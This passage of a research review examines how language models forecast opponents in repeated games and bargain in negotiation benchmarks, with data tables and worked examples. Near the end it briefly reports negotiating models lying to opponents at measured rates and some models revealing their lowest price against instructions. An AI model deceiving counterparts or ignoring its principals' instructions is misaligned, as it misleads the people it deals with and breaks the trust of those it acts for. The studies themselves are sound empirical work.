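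The evidence that payoff improved without good forecasts comes from two related models. The forecasting test had only 60 predictions, and its wording differed from that of the live games. Even so, it is hard to argue that learning to copy winning moves taught the models to estimate the opponent's probabilities.

### Training on the opponent's true probabilities

The simulator gives the exact value of q, so the researchers could also train a model on the correct forecast. They generated 240 ten-round matches in which a formula chose the agent's moves, with the chance of a 1 rising and falling in a wave. Qwen2.5-7B learned to state the probability of the opponent's next move from the moves so far. The prompt also gave the opponent's order, its settings, and the quantities it tracks with their starting values, but not their current values or the update rules.

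On 60 new matches, this cut the mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant forecast. A typical error fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The model was still fairly accurate in 30-round games, which were three times as long as those in its training. Its mean squared error there was 0.022, compared with 0.050 for a forecast based on the frequency of the opponent's past moves.

Xie and colleagues trained a second model to write out the opponent's whole internal state (37 numbers for an order-2 opponent) before forecasting. It did much worse, with an error of 0.070 even when the researchers counted only its valid answers. At test time, this model had to build each state from its own previous one, so its mistakes may have accumulated. Its training was also shorter, so the result doesn't show that tracking the full state is a bad idea in general.

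When the researchers removed the opponent's specification from the prompt, the first model's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 on a fresh set of matches. All the opponents had the same settings, so the model mainly lost information about whether it faced an order-0, order-1 or order-2 player.

Part of that fourfold increase may have come from the unfamiliar prompt, since every training example had included the specification. To test this, the researchers continued the training in two versions, using the same games and number of updates. The first always included the specification, and the second left it out of half the examples. When tested without the specification, the first had an error of 0.049 and the second 0.034, about 32% lower. With it, both had an error of about 0.009. Training on incomplete prompts therefore helped, but withholding the opponent's type still almost quadrupled the error.

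Forecasts became more accurate against order-1 and order-2 opponents but less accurate against order-0 opponents. Against order-2 opponents, they were more accurate on average than a constant forecast, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Some of the remaining gap comes from limited evidence rather than a failure of the model. Ten rounds are often too few to tell the three types apart, so even a perfect reasoner would forecast less accurately without the label. A fairer standard would be the best forecast possible from the same moves.

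The researchers haven't yet tested either continuation in live play, but they did test an earlier model that had learned to predict the opponent's actual moves. Across 60 matches against opponents of orders 3 to 5, average payoff rose from −9.4 to +0.3 when an external rule turned the model's forecasts into actions. Better forecasts can apparently stop a model from losing, but this model didn't have to choose its own response.

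### Reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement-learning runs, Qwen2.5-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The first long run rewarded the model for correctly predicting the opponent's move and then responding correctly to it. The table gives average scores per match after 600 updates.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
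|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Biased random | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Order 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Order 1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Order 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model became very good at beating the script that alternation also beats, and roughly broke even against the opponents that model it. The researchers have no matching scores from before the run, so the table doesn't show how much of this came from reinforcement learning. But between 100 and 600 updates, the clearest change was a rise in its scores against win-stay/lose-shift. In other runs, where the model generated new games between rounds of training, more updates brought no steady gain.

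A later run rewarded accurate probabilities directly. After 120 updates, the model's forecast, best response and final move agreed more than 99% of the time. But in live games its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost 4.4 points a match. All 120 updates reused one batch of games, so live play may have included situations that the training didn't cover. The researchers don't claim to have established that this caused the poor results.

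In one trial, the model's average score as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3, while its accuracy at predicting the opponent's moves fell from 70% to 60%. The trial had only six matches in each role, so the sizes of these changes are very uncertain.

### Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's beliefs

Small models may just be poor at this sort of calculation, so Xie and colleagues ran separate tests on GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. They first gave it the opponent's exact update rules and had it carry the opponent's state forward from round to round. In 52 of 54 predictions, its probability was within 0.001 of the true value, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

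Without the rules or the opponent's type, GPT-5.4 did far worse. Over 24 new matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.064 when it stated only q, and 0.059 when it first stated what the opponent believed. The difference could be chance. A small predictor the researchers had trained on other games of the same kind reached 0.019 from the same moves. The moves contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although the predictor had practiced against these opponents.

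GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. This gap sounds worse than it is because the opponents' beliefs were typically only 0.11 away from 50%, so always answering 50% was hard to beat. GPT-5.4's reports were typically off by 0.16. In a smaller test, asking for a further layer of belief or showing the model its earlier reports gave mixed results.

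The researchers then replaced the model's own estimate of b with another value and asked for a forecast and a move, using the same 54 decisions from six recorded games each time. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. With the true beliefs, its forecast error also fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and its regret, the expected payoff lost by choosing the wrong action, fell by 0.19 points a round.

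True beliefs also led to better scores than beliefs shuffled in from other games, by 0.30 points a round, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt. The two differences imply that GPT-5.4's own estimates led to scores about 0.11 points a round better than shuffled ones did. Its estimates were inaccurate in size but apparently in the right direction fairly often.

*Beyond Successful Play* concludes that using information about an opponent is easier than inferring it, but this game makes using it very easy. A hider that expects a 1 will probably play 0, so the seeker should play 0. A seeker that expects a 1 will probably play 1, so the hider should also play 0. As long as the opponent has no built-in preference for one action, the best move in either role is the opposite of what the opponent expects. A program following that rule would have got all 54 decisions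 right. GPT-5.4 got 52 right, which shows that it can take one step from a belief to an action. It doesn't show how the model would use a belief in a negotiation, where knowing what the other side expects rarely determines what to offer.

A smaller model may fail even at this step. In a similar test on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, swapping true beliefs for shuffled ones changed 62 of 600 moves but didn't change how often the model chose the best action. Its forecasts weren't clearly better with true beliefs either.

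Some opponents are also easier to read than others. In the prisoner's dilemma games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the model soon recognised the program that always defects. The k-ToM opponents are much harder to read because they keep changing their play in response to the agent and have no lasting preference for either action.

The 96.3% is also not a win rate, because the games were recorded. The researchers didn't measure how much GPT-5.4 would earn in a live match if it received the true belief every round. They suggest that future games use opponents whose past moves and rewards look alike but who require different responses once the agent has seen revealing feedback.

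## Using knowledge of the opponent in bargaining

A negotiator who knows what the other side wants should give up things it values little but the other side values highly, in return for something it values more.

Suppose a buyer and a car dealer have only the delivery date and the warranty left to settle. The table shows how many points each option is worth to each side.

| Term | Option | Buyer | Seller |
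|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| Delivery | 4 weeks | 5 | 20 |
| Delivery | 6 weeks | 0 | 40 |
| Warranty | None | 0 | 10 |
| Warranty | Basic | 20 | 5 |
| Warranty | Extended | 40 | 0 |

If the buyer and seller compromise halfway on both terms, each gets 25 points. A seller who knows that the buyer cares mostly about the warranty can do better by offering the extended warranty in return for six-week delivery. The seller loses 5 points on the warranty but gains 20 from the later delivery, and both sides end up with 40. A tougher seller could insist on six weeks and offer only the basic warranty. The seller would then get 45 points and the buyer 20, so this works only if the buyer would rather accept 20 than walk away.

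The same knowledge can also hurt the seller. If the seller upgrades the warranty because the buyer wants that, and asks for nothing in return, the buyer gets 45 points and the seller gets 20, which is less than the seller would have got knowing nothing. The combined total still rises from 50 to 65, so someone who looked only at the total would think the seller had used its knowledge well.

### Telling one side what the other wants

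Cosentino and colleagues found a similar pattern in their car negotiations. Qwen3-235B agents had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, color and service plan, and the researchers drew new preferences for every negotiation. In some conditions, an agent's prompt also labeled the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 is the point where an agent would walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

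| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, a loss that could easily be chance. Knowing the buyer's priorities doesn't seem to have helped the seller.

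The scores seem to cover only completed deals, because their standard errors are too small for scores that include many zeros. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, informing the Qwen seller leaves the buyer's average almost unchanged (0.566 before, 0.561 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.388 to 0.314. With DeepSeek-R1, unlike with Qwen, failures did not become more common.

To see what went wrong, the researchers scored each change of offer in two ways. The concession score measures movement towards what the agent believes the other side wants:

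c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

The sum covers every term f that the agent mentions when reasoning about the other side. The direction d_f is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it wants less, and Δ_f is how far the agent's offer moved, as a share of the possible range. Own gain measures movement on the agent's own K most important terms:

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

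The weight θ_k is positive if the agent wants more of term k and negative if it wants less. Suppose a seller's top three priorities are a high price, slow delivery and a large down payment. The seller lowers the price by 0.2 because it believes the buyer wants that, and changes nothing else. Then c is 0.2 and g is −0.2 / 3, or about −0.07. If the seller also asks for something in return by lengthening delivery by 0.5 in the same offer, g becomes (−0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.10.

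Agents usually gained almost nothing, or lost value, when they made concessions. In the Qwen negotiations where only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and DeepSeek-R1 buyers were similarly accommodating. Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted.

Own gain is a rough measure because it weights all top priorities equally. A seller who gives up 0.4 on its third priority to gain 0.3 on its first gets a negative score, even if the first matters far more. The measure also ignores anything the other side gives back in its next offer. But the final deals support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior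 got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

A separate language model extracted the agents' beliefs from their reasoning and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's top five preferences and got its direction right. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Since the list in their prompt gave the answers, this shows only that they read it and referred to it. At least one also saw how to use it. Before any offers, this buyer noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or down payment, and concluded that "those are areas I can push on".

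In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the opening price seemed to matter more than the two sides' preferences. The final price closely followed the first price either side named and was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. In an efficient deal, the price would have depended on those preferences, because each term would mostly favor the side that values it more.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade. Before each offer, both sides had to fill in a template with something to concede, something to demand and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the template raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%. It also did not bring deals closer to the efficient frontier, the set of deals where neither side can gain without the other losing. The average distance from the frontier was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it.

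One negotiation shows how sensible plans can conflict. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000, which undid the exchange the buyer had proposed. Because both sides always used the template together, the experiment can't show whether it would help an agent whose opponent doesn't use it.

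The list of priorities improved the deals overall. Without the template, informing both sides cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents found some of the available trades, but the side with the information didn't reliably benefit from them.

Other studies suggest that language models can find mutually beneficial trades. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with each other. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96% of the highest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of business school students who had taken a negotiation course. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80%. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a language model acting as a mediator interviewed both sides in confidence after they had reached a first agreement, and found gains they had missed. But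 a mediator has no position of its own to protect, and high joint gains don't show that either party could use private knowledge to its own advantage.

### Splitting lost surplus into three parts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (May 2026), tested what agents lose by misjudging the opponent and what they lose by acting badly on what they know. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, agents negotiate a single price with a program that has a hidden reservation value, a hidden urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

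Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of three situations and six opponent styles. In one situation a deal is possible, in another a deal is possible and the opponent is in more of a hurry, and in the third no price suits both sides. The opponent is a program, and its styles differ in how strongly it reacts to the agent's moves and how much its messages reveal.

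An agent can estimate the program's reservation value from its prices. In each round, the program moves its price a fraction of the way toward that value, with some noise. Suppose a seller asks for £100, then £92, then £85.60. The second step is 80% as large as the first, which suggests that the seller moves 20% of the remaining distance each time. The first step of £8 would then be 20% of £40, which puts the reservation value at £60. In the benchmark, the noise and the program's reactions to the agent make this calculation less exact.

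To split the losses, the researchers compare four average payoffs:

- B is the agent's payoff when it has to infer the opponent's hidden characteristics itself.
- P is its payoff when it receives the correct probabilities for those characteristics, given the negotiation so far.
- R is its payoff when it receives the true characteristics.
- O is the payoff of a reference strategy calculated from the program's rules.

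The total loss is O − B. Adding and subtracting P and R splits it into three parts:

O − B = (P − B) + (R − P) + (O − R)

The first part is the loss from poor inference, the second is the loss from remaining uncertainty, and the third is the loss from poor control, when the agent knows the facts but still chooses badly. If the four payoffs are 50, 52, 70 and 80, the total loss is 30, of which 2 comes from inference, 18 from uncertainty and 10 from control.

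The table shows each part as a share of the model's total loss. The paper gives most of these figures, and the rest follow because each row adds up to 100%.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

A negative inference figure means that giving the agent the correct probabilities made it do worse. A negative control figure means that an agent given the opponent's true characteristics beat the reference strategy. One possible reason is that the reference strategy is optimal given only the probabilities of each type of opponent, so an agent given the opponent's actual type has an advantage over it.

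The 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 means that replacing the model's own beliefs with the correct probabilities barely helped. This could be because the model already infers well, or because it doesn't know how to use probabilities. Giving it the true characteristics helped a great deal.

A reservation value is much easier to use than a list of priorities, which may explain why that gain seems to contradict the car negotiations. A buyer who learns that the seller will take £60 can hold out for a price just above that, while a seller who learns that the buyer wants a long warranty still has to decide what to demand for it. The models also differ, and Claude Opus 4.7 might have done better than Qwen3-235B in the car negotiations.

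### High deal rates and stable styles

Most of these differences don't show up in deal rates. When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time. But among the models with a deal rate of 97% or more, the average share of the surplus (the gap between the two reservation values) ranged from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which had the highest deal rate at 99.9%, to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

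GPT-4o-mini agreed to only 52% of the possible deals and captured 19% of the surplus. A script that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room each round captured 39%.

In a version with business costs and 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed-concession script earned $48,776, so the best models clearly beat these scripts.

Models with more accurate beliefs about their opponent didn't reliably get better deals. Grok 4.20 estimated the opponent's characteristics most accurately but captured only 0.60 of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini captured more than three times as much surplus.

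The stronger models' estimates also failed to improve over ten rounds, and some got worse. Most of the error came from guesses about stance. The lack of improvement could partly be a selection effect, because easy opponents settle early and harder ones remain in the later rounds. Still, an agent that learned well from each new offer should usually have become more accurate.

All 13 models captured less surplus when the opponent's messages gave clues to its stance than when they didn't. The losses ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and were clearly different from zero for nine models. An agent can always ignore a message, so extra clues shouldn't make a good negotiator do worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and pressure made them play erratically. The loss shrank for all 11 models tested with real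 Amazon products and price histories, perhaps because they could rely on the product's usual price instead.

Each model also had a recognizable bargaining style. Some opened ambitiously and held firm, some opened ambitiously and then conceded, and others started near the middle, accepted quickly or refused too often. No model changed category when it faced a different style of opponent, and behavior varied much less across opponents than across models.

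This looks like scripted play, since an opponent-aware agent should treat an urgent, conciliatory opponent differently from a patient, aggressive one. It isn't proof, because the categories are broad and an agent could adjust its concessions within one. The optimal strategy might also stay in the same category against all six opponent styles. Classifying the reference strategy the same way would show how much change to expect.

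### Opening high and conceding

Fixed bargaining styles can be profitable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models played both roles against one another and themselves. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It captured 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of the possible deals, both the highest among sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest results among buyers, with 24% of the surplus and 86% of the deals. In a typical round, it gave up two thirds of its remaining room to concede, the most of any buyer.

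o3 also got different prices from different buyers. It captured 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against another copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which the seller uses a series of offers to discover how much each buyer will pay.

A fixed script could produce the same pattern. Suppose a seller with a cost of £100 always opens at £304 and then gives up 55% of its remaining margin each round. Its prices are £304, £192, £141 and £119. A buyer who accepts anything below £200 pays £192, and one who holds out for less than £150 pays £141. The seller gets more from the impatient buyer without having learned anything about either. To establish that o3 was modelling its opponents, the researchers would have to show that o3's offers changed with the buyer's behavior in a way such a script can't explain.

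The tournament shows more clearly that some models give in to pressure. In negotiations where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of its games against o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Overall, o3 as a buyer got sellers to go below their cost in 5% of such negotiations, while no other buyer did so in more than 0.4%. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares models with the equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games, and also found that they conceded too much and were vulnerable to pressure and anchoring.

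Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgments. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having models negotiate with copies of themselves 100 times, with new costs and values each time. The researchers expressed the opening and final prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The correlation between opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

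The price rescaling probably accounts for part of these correlations. Suppose the seller always opens at 50, the final price is always 45, and the buyer's value is 70. With a cost of 20, the rescaled opening and final prices are 0.60 and 0.50. With a cost of 40, they are 0.33 and 0.17. The two rescaled prices fall together even though the actual prices never change. This could well have happened here, because the opening prices were often 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever the seller's cost.

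The sellers' habit of opening at round numbers suggests that they are following a script. A buyer can therefore learn little about a seller's cost from the opening price and should give it little weight. A cleaner test of anchoring would change only the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) compares camera negotiations that start at $550 and $520. It also describes smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini backtracking as buyers, by offering one price and then a lower one.

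Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared the concessions of people and four small OpenAI models in a house sale. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer in round x, d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total movement, a sets how suddenly the offers change, and c sets when they change fastest. This curve can describe a negotiator who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again, which a curve that only speeds up or only slows down cannot.

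People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, which gave the buyer all the surplus. When playing the seller, some of the models revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions.

The researchers then varied the time pressure on one or both sides and the quality of their alternatives to the deal. When the prompt included details of the house and similar sales, the models' prices hardly changed with who had the stronger position. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

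*PieArena* gives a reason to doubt it. GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus in 68 property price negotiations with business school students, but it was always the buyer, which may have helped. In 40 multi-issue job negotiations, where GPT-5 also had extra tools for tracking preferences and planning, it took 46%, which was not significantly different from half.

### Is accommodation a choice?

Models may be accommodating because of how companies train them, even if they are capable of bargaining harder. A model trained to be helpful may concede to please the other party, or it may prefer fair deals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) attributes early concessions to the tendency to please, citing evidence that training on human ratings makes models agree with people too readily. An instruction can't supply a missing skill, but if training is the cause, a clear instruction might solve much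 of the problem.

The prompts in the car negotiations encouraged agreement by telling agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. Since the researchers set the reservation value at the worst possible contract, nearly every deal was above it. But the prompts also told informed agents to maximize their own utility and never to give up anything the other side wanted without getting something in return. The informed sellers still made concessions and got little back.

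A preference for fairness doesn't explain the results well. A seller aiming for an equal outcome could have used the buyer's priorities to narrow the gap between their scores, but telling the Qwen seller those priorities widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.32. The seller couldn't see these scores, though, so it might have tried to reach an equal outcome and failed.

Direct tests of fairness also give conflicting results. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the preferences of Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game. In the standard model of fairness preferences, Gemma's guilt parameter of 0.54 means that each pound by which it is ahead lowers its utility as much as losing 54p. Giving away £1 reduces its lead by £2, which is worth £1.08 to it, so it would keep sharing until the split was equal.

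But these estimates are rough. The paper estimates Gemma's aversion to being behind at 0.45, which implies that it should reject offers below about 24%, but it accepted almost any positive offer.

The four models in *Outraged AI* (2025), including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished even a 16–14 split more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected their decisions less. Models like these will probably resist deals that favor the other side.

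Training may also distort what models expect from people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Each pair was a base model and a version trained further, usually to follow instructions and match human preferences. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining. The further-trained versions did better in games played once and in the first round of longer games, where people's choices are closer to those recommended in game theory.

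This study tested prediction rather than play, but it suggests that helpfulness and inability aren't entirely separate explanations. A trained model's concession may look generous but come from a wrong prediction that the other side will return the favor.

Instructions to bargain harder have had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Telling the agents to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

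Permission to be tough didn't noticeably help the agents, which suggests that politeness wasn't all that held them back. But participants chose their own instructions, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the large competition between negotiating agents reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), agents whose prompts emphasized dominance won a larger share of the value in completed deals. These prompts didn't significantly change how often agents reached a deal or how much value they created together.

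Models also refuse deals and mislead opponents, which a simple tendency to please wouldn't explain. When no deal was possible in TERMS-Bench, 12 of 13 models never agreed to one, and the other did so in about 0.2% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, failed mainly by refusing good deals. In *PieArena*'s negotiations between different models, a judge model put the lie rate at 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

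Some evidence suggests that models are too agreeable by default. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents earned about as much as people, but by making generous proposals designed to win acceptance. Bayesian agents earned more than either. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models rejected offers in at most 3% of their actions before training. Training made them reject offers regularly. In a job interview task, it also raised the share of messages with firm language, such as "final offer", from 2% to 43%, though the models generally stayed courteous.

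*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly describes models starting to make ambitious opening offers and firm counteroffers when training rewards surplus. The training could have removed a habit of giving in, taught a new skill, or done both.

A more direct test would be to pause the car negotiation and ask an informed seller which trade would raise its own score most and how the buyer would respond. A seller that names a profitable trade but then offers a worse one is probably choosing to accommodate the buyer, while one that can't name a profitable trade lacks the skill. The give/ask template came close to this test by requiring the agents to demand something for every concession, so politeness alone can't explain why their deals got no better. The colliding offers over the trade-in suggest that the agents struggled to plan for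 the other side's reply.

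## Eliciting opponent-aware reasoning with prompts

The give/ask template in the car negotiations specified what agents should put in an offer, but didn't require them to predict the reply. Social chain-of-thought prompts the agent to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own.

Suppose an agent and its opponent each choose between football and ballet, and score only if they choose the same thing. Football gives the agent 10 points and the opponent 7, while ballet gives the agent 7 and the opponent 10. The opponent has alternated since round 1, starting with football, and it is now round 6. The first prompt gives the rules and the five rounds so far, then asks what the opponent will choose. The agent answers "ballet". The second prompt includes this prediction and asks for the agent's own choice. Given that prediction, football would earn the agent nothing and ballet would earn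 it 7 points, so it should choose ballet.

### Acting on a correct prediction

Akata, Schulz and colleagues named the technique in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), though they had already prompted for a prediction before the choice in the paper's first version, posted in 2023. They tested it on GPT-4 in ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, the game above. Without the prompt, GPT-4 chose football in every round against the alternating opponent. The two matched half the time, so GPT-4 scored 50 of a possible 85 points. Changing the labels, cover stories and payoffs didn't get it to alternate.

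However, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. With social chain-of-thought, it also began to alternate in round 5. It then matched its opponent in 80% of rounds, which works out to 71 points.

The prompt therefore seems to have helped GPT-4 act on something it could already predict. But without the prompt, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't reason before choosing. The comparison can't rule out that a general instruction to think first would have helped too.

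Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prompt. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the prompted version and scored more points. The reported scores are the people's, so they don't show how much GPT-4 gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the prompt, but people's scores were about the same.

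The prompt may help less in the prisoner's dilemma. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes social chain-of-thought as a rule of picking the opponent's most likely next move, then choosing the best response for this round. An agent that followed the rule exactly would defect whatever it predicted, because the reward for cooperating comes only in later rounds. Kang's simulations of Qwen 3.5-27B playing copies of itself in five repeated games fitted this account. GPT-4 sometimes cooperated, so it can't have followed the rule exactly.

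### Payoffs in the inspection game

Sohail and colleagues ran a much larger test between August and October 2025, with 2,099 model agents and 251 people. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models, so the large number of agents makes the averages precise but doesn't add variety.

In the inspection game, 67 people and 399 agents played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and took into account what the employee expected it to do. The people believed they were playing against a real person. Before each choice, the models received the last ten rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 played with and without social chain-of-thought, while GPT-5 played only without it because it already reasons before answering.

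The published figures imply that the employee earns 50 cents a round for working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. (Human players earned points instead of cents.) An employee who flips a coin to decide would win half the rounds and average 25 cents a round, whatever the employer does.

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds won | Chose to work | Switched choice |
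|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.2 | 28% | – | – |
| Gemini, prompted | 22.4 | 45% | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 36% | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, prompted | 25.1 | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 37% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 27.8 | 56% | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 53% | 34% | 53% |
| People | about 27 | 55% | 34% | 46% |

All three models did much better with the prompt. GPT-4.1 with the prompt and GPT-5 without it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference in either case.

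### What changed if the forecasts were poor

Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did clearly worse, yet both models earned far more when they had to make predictions.

This is because their unprompted play was even worse. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in almost every round, so the employer learned to inspect, and the two models won little more than a third of the time. Once they had to make a prediction and respond to it, their choices varied and they were harder for the employer to exploit.

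In this game, an agent that always responds correctly to its prediction wins only when the prediction is right, so its win rate equals its accuracy. With prompting, Gemini won 45% of its rounds, DeepSeek 50% and GPT-4.1 56%, which fits the finding that Gemini predicted worse than chance, DeepSeek at chance and GPT-4.1 better than chance. Gemini's payoff was higher despite its poor forecasts because winning 45% of rounds is still better than winning 28%.

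The models could therefore have made most of the improvement without any forecasting. Choosing by coin flip would have earned slightly more than prompted Gemini and the same as prompted DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 cents a round, but the first 6.5 cents only brought it level with a coin flip. The other 2.8 cents are the best evidence in this game that the prompt produced useful forecasts.

Even that evidence is uncertain, because prompted GPT-4.1 switched choices in 70% of rounds, more than a coin flip would, and frequent switching alone might do well against this particular employer. With only eight groups of models and people, the correlation between switching and payoffs could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.95, so it doesn't settle this. Comparing the prompted model with a script that switches at random in 70% of rounds would show how much GPT-4.1's forecasts added. A prompt that asks the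 model to vary its choices without predicting anything would be another useful control.

### What the fitted models add

Sohail and colleagues argue that the prompt also made the reasoning more sophisticated. They fitted four models to each group's choices: the reward learner, fictitious play, influence play, and a "biased coin" that works with the same probability in every round.

Influence play extends fictitious play by one term. Let p be the probability that the employee gives to "no inspection". After each round, the employee updates it:

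new p = p + η × (a − p) + κ × (w − e)

Here a is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did, and w is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not. The employee estimates e, the probability the employer had given to the employee working. The weight η sets how much the employee learns from the employer's move, and κ sets how much it learns from the employer's likely reaction to the employee's move. If κ is zero, the formula becomes a form of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight.

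Suppose p is 0.5, e is 0.2, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employee shirks and the employer inspects. The inspection lowers p by 0.15, and the shirking lowers it by another 0.02 because the employer will now expect more shirking. The new p is 0.33, so the employee should work next.

| Model | Best fit without the prompt | Best fit with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | No learning rule beat the biased coin | Influence play |
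| DeepSeek | Repeats what paid off | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | Repeats what paid off | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | Not tested |

The labels in the middle column mean little. In simulation, the best-fitting model for unprompted DeepSeek chose to work 66% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 1% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 5%. These agents hardly learned from reward and kept shirking.

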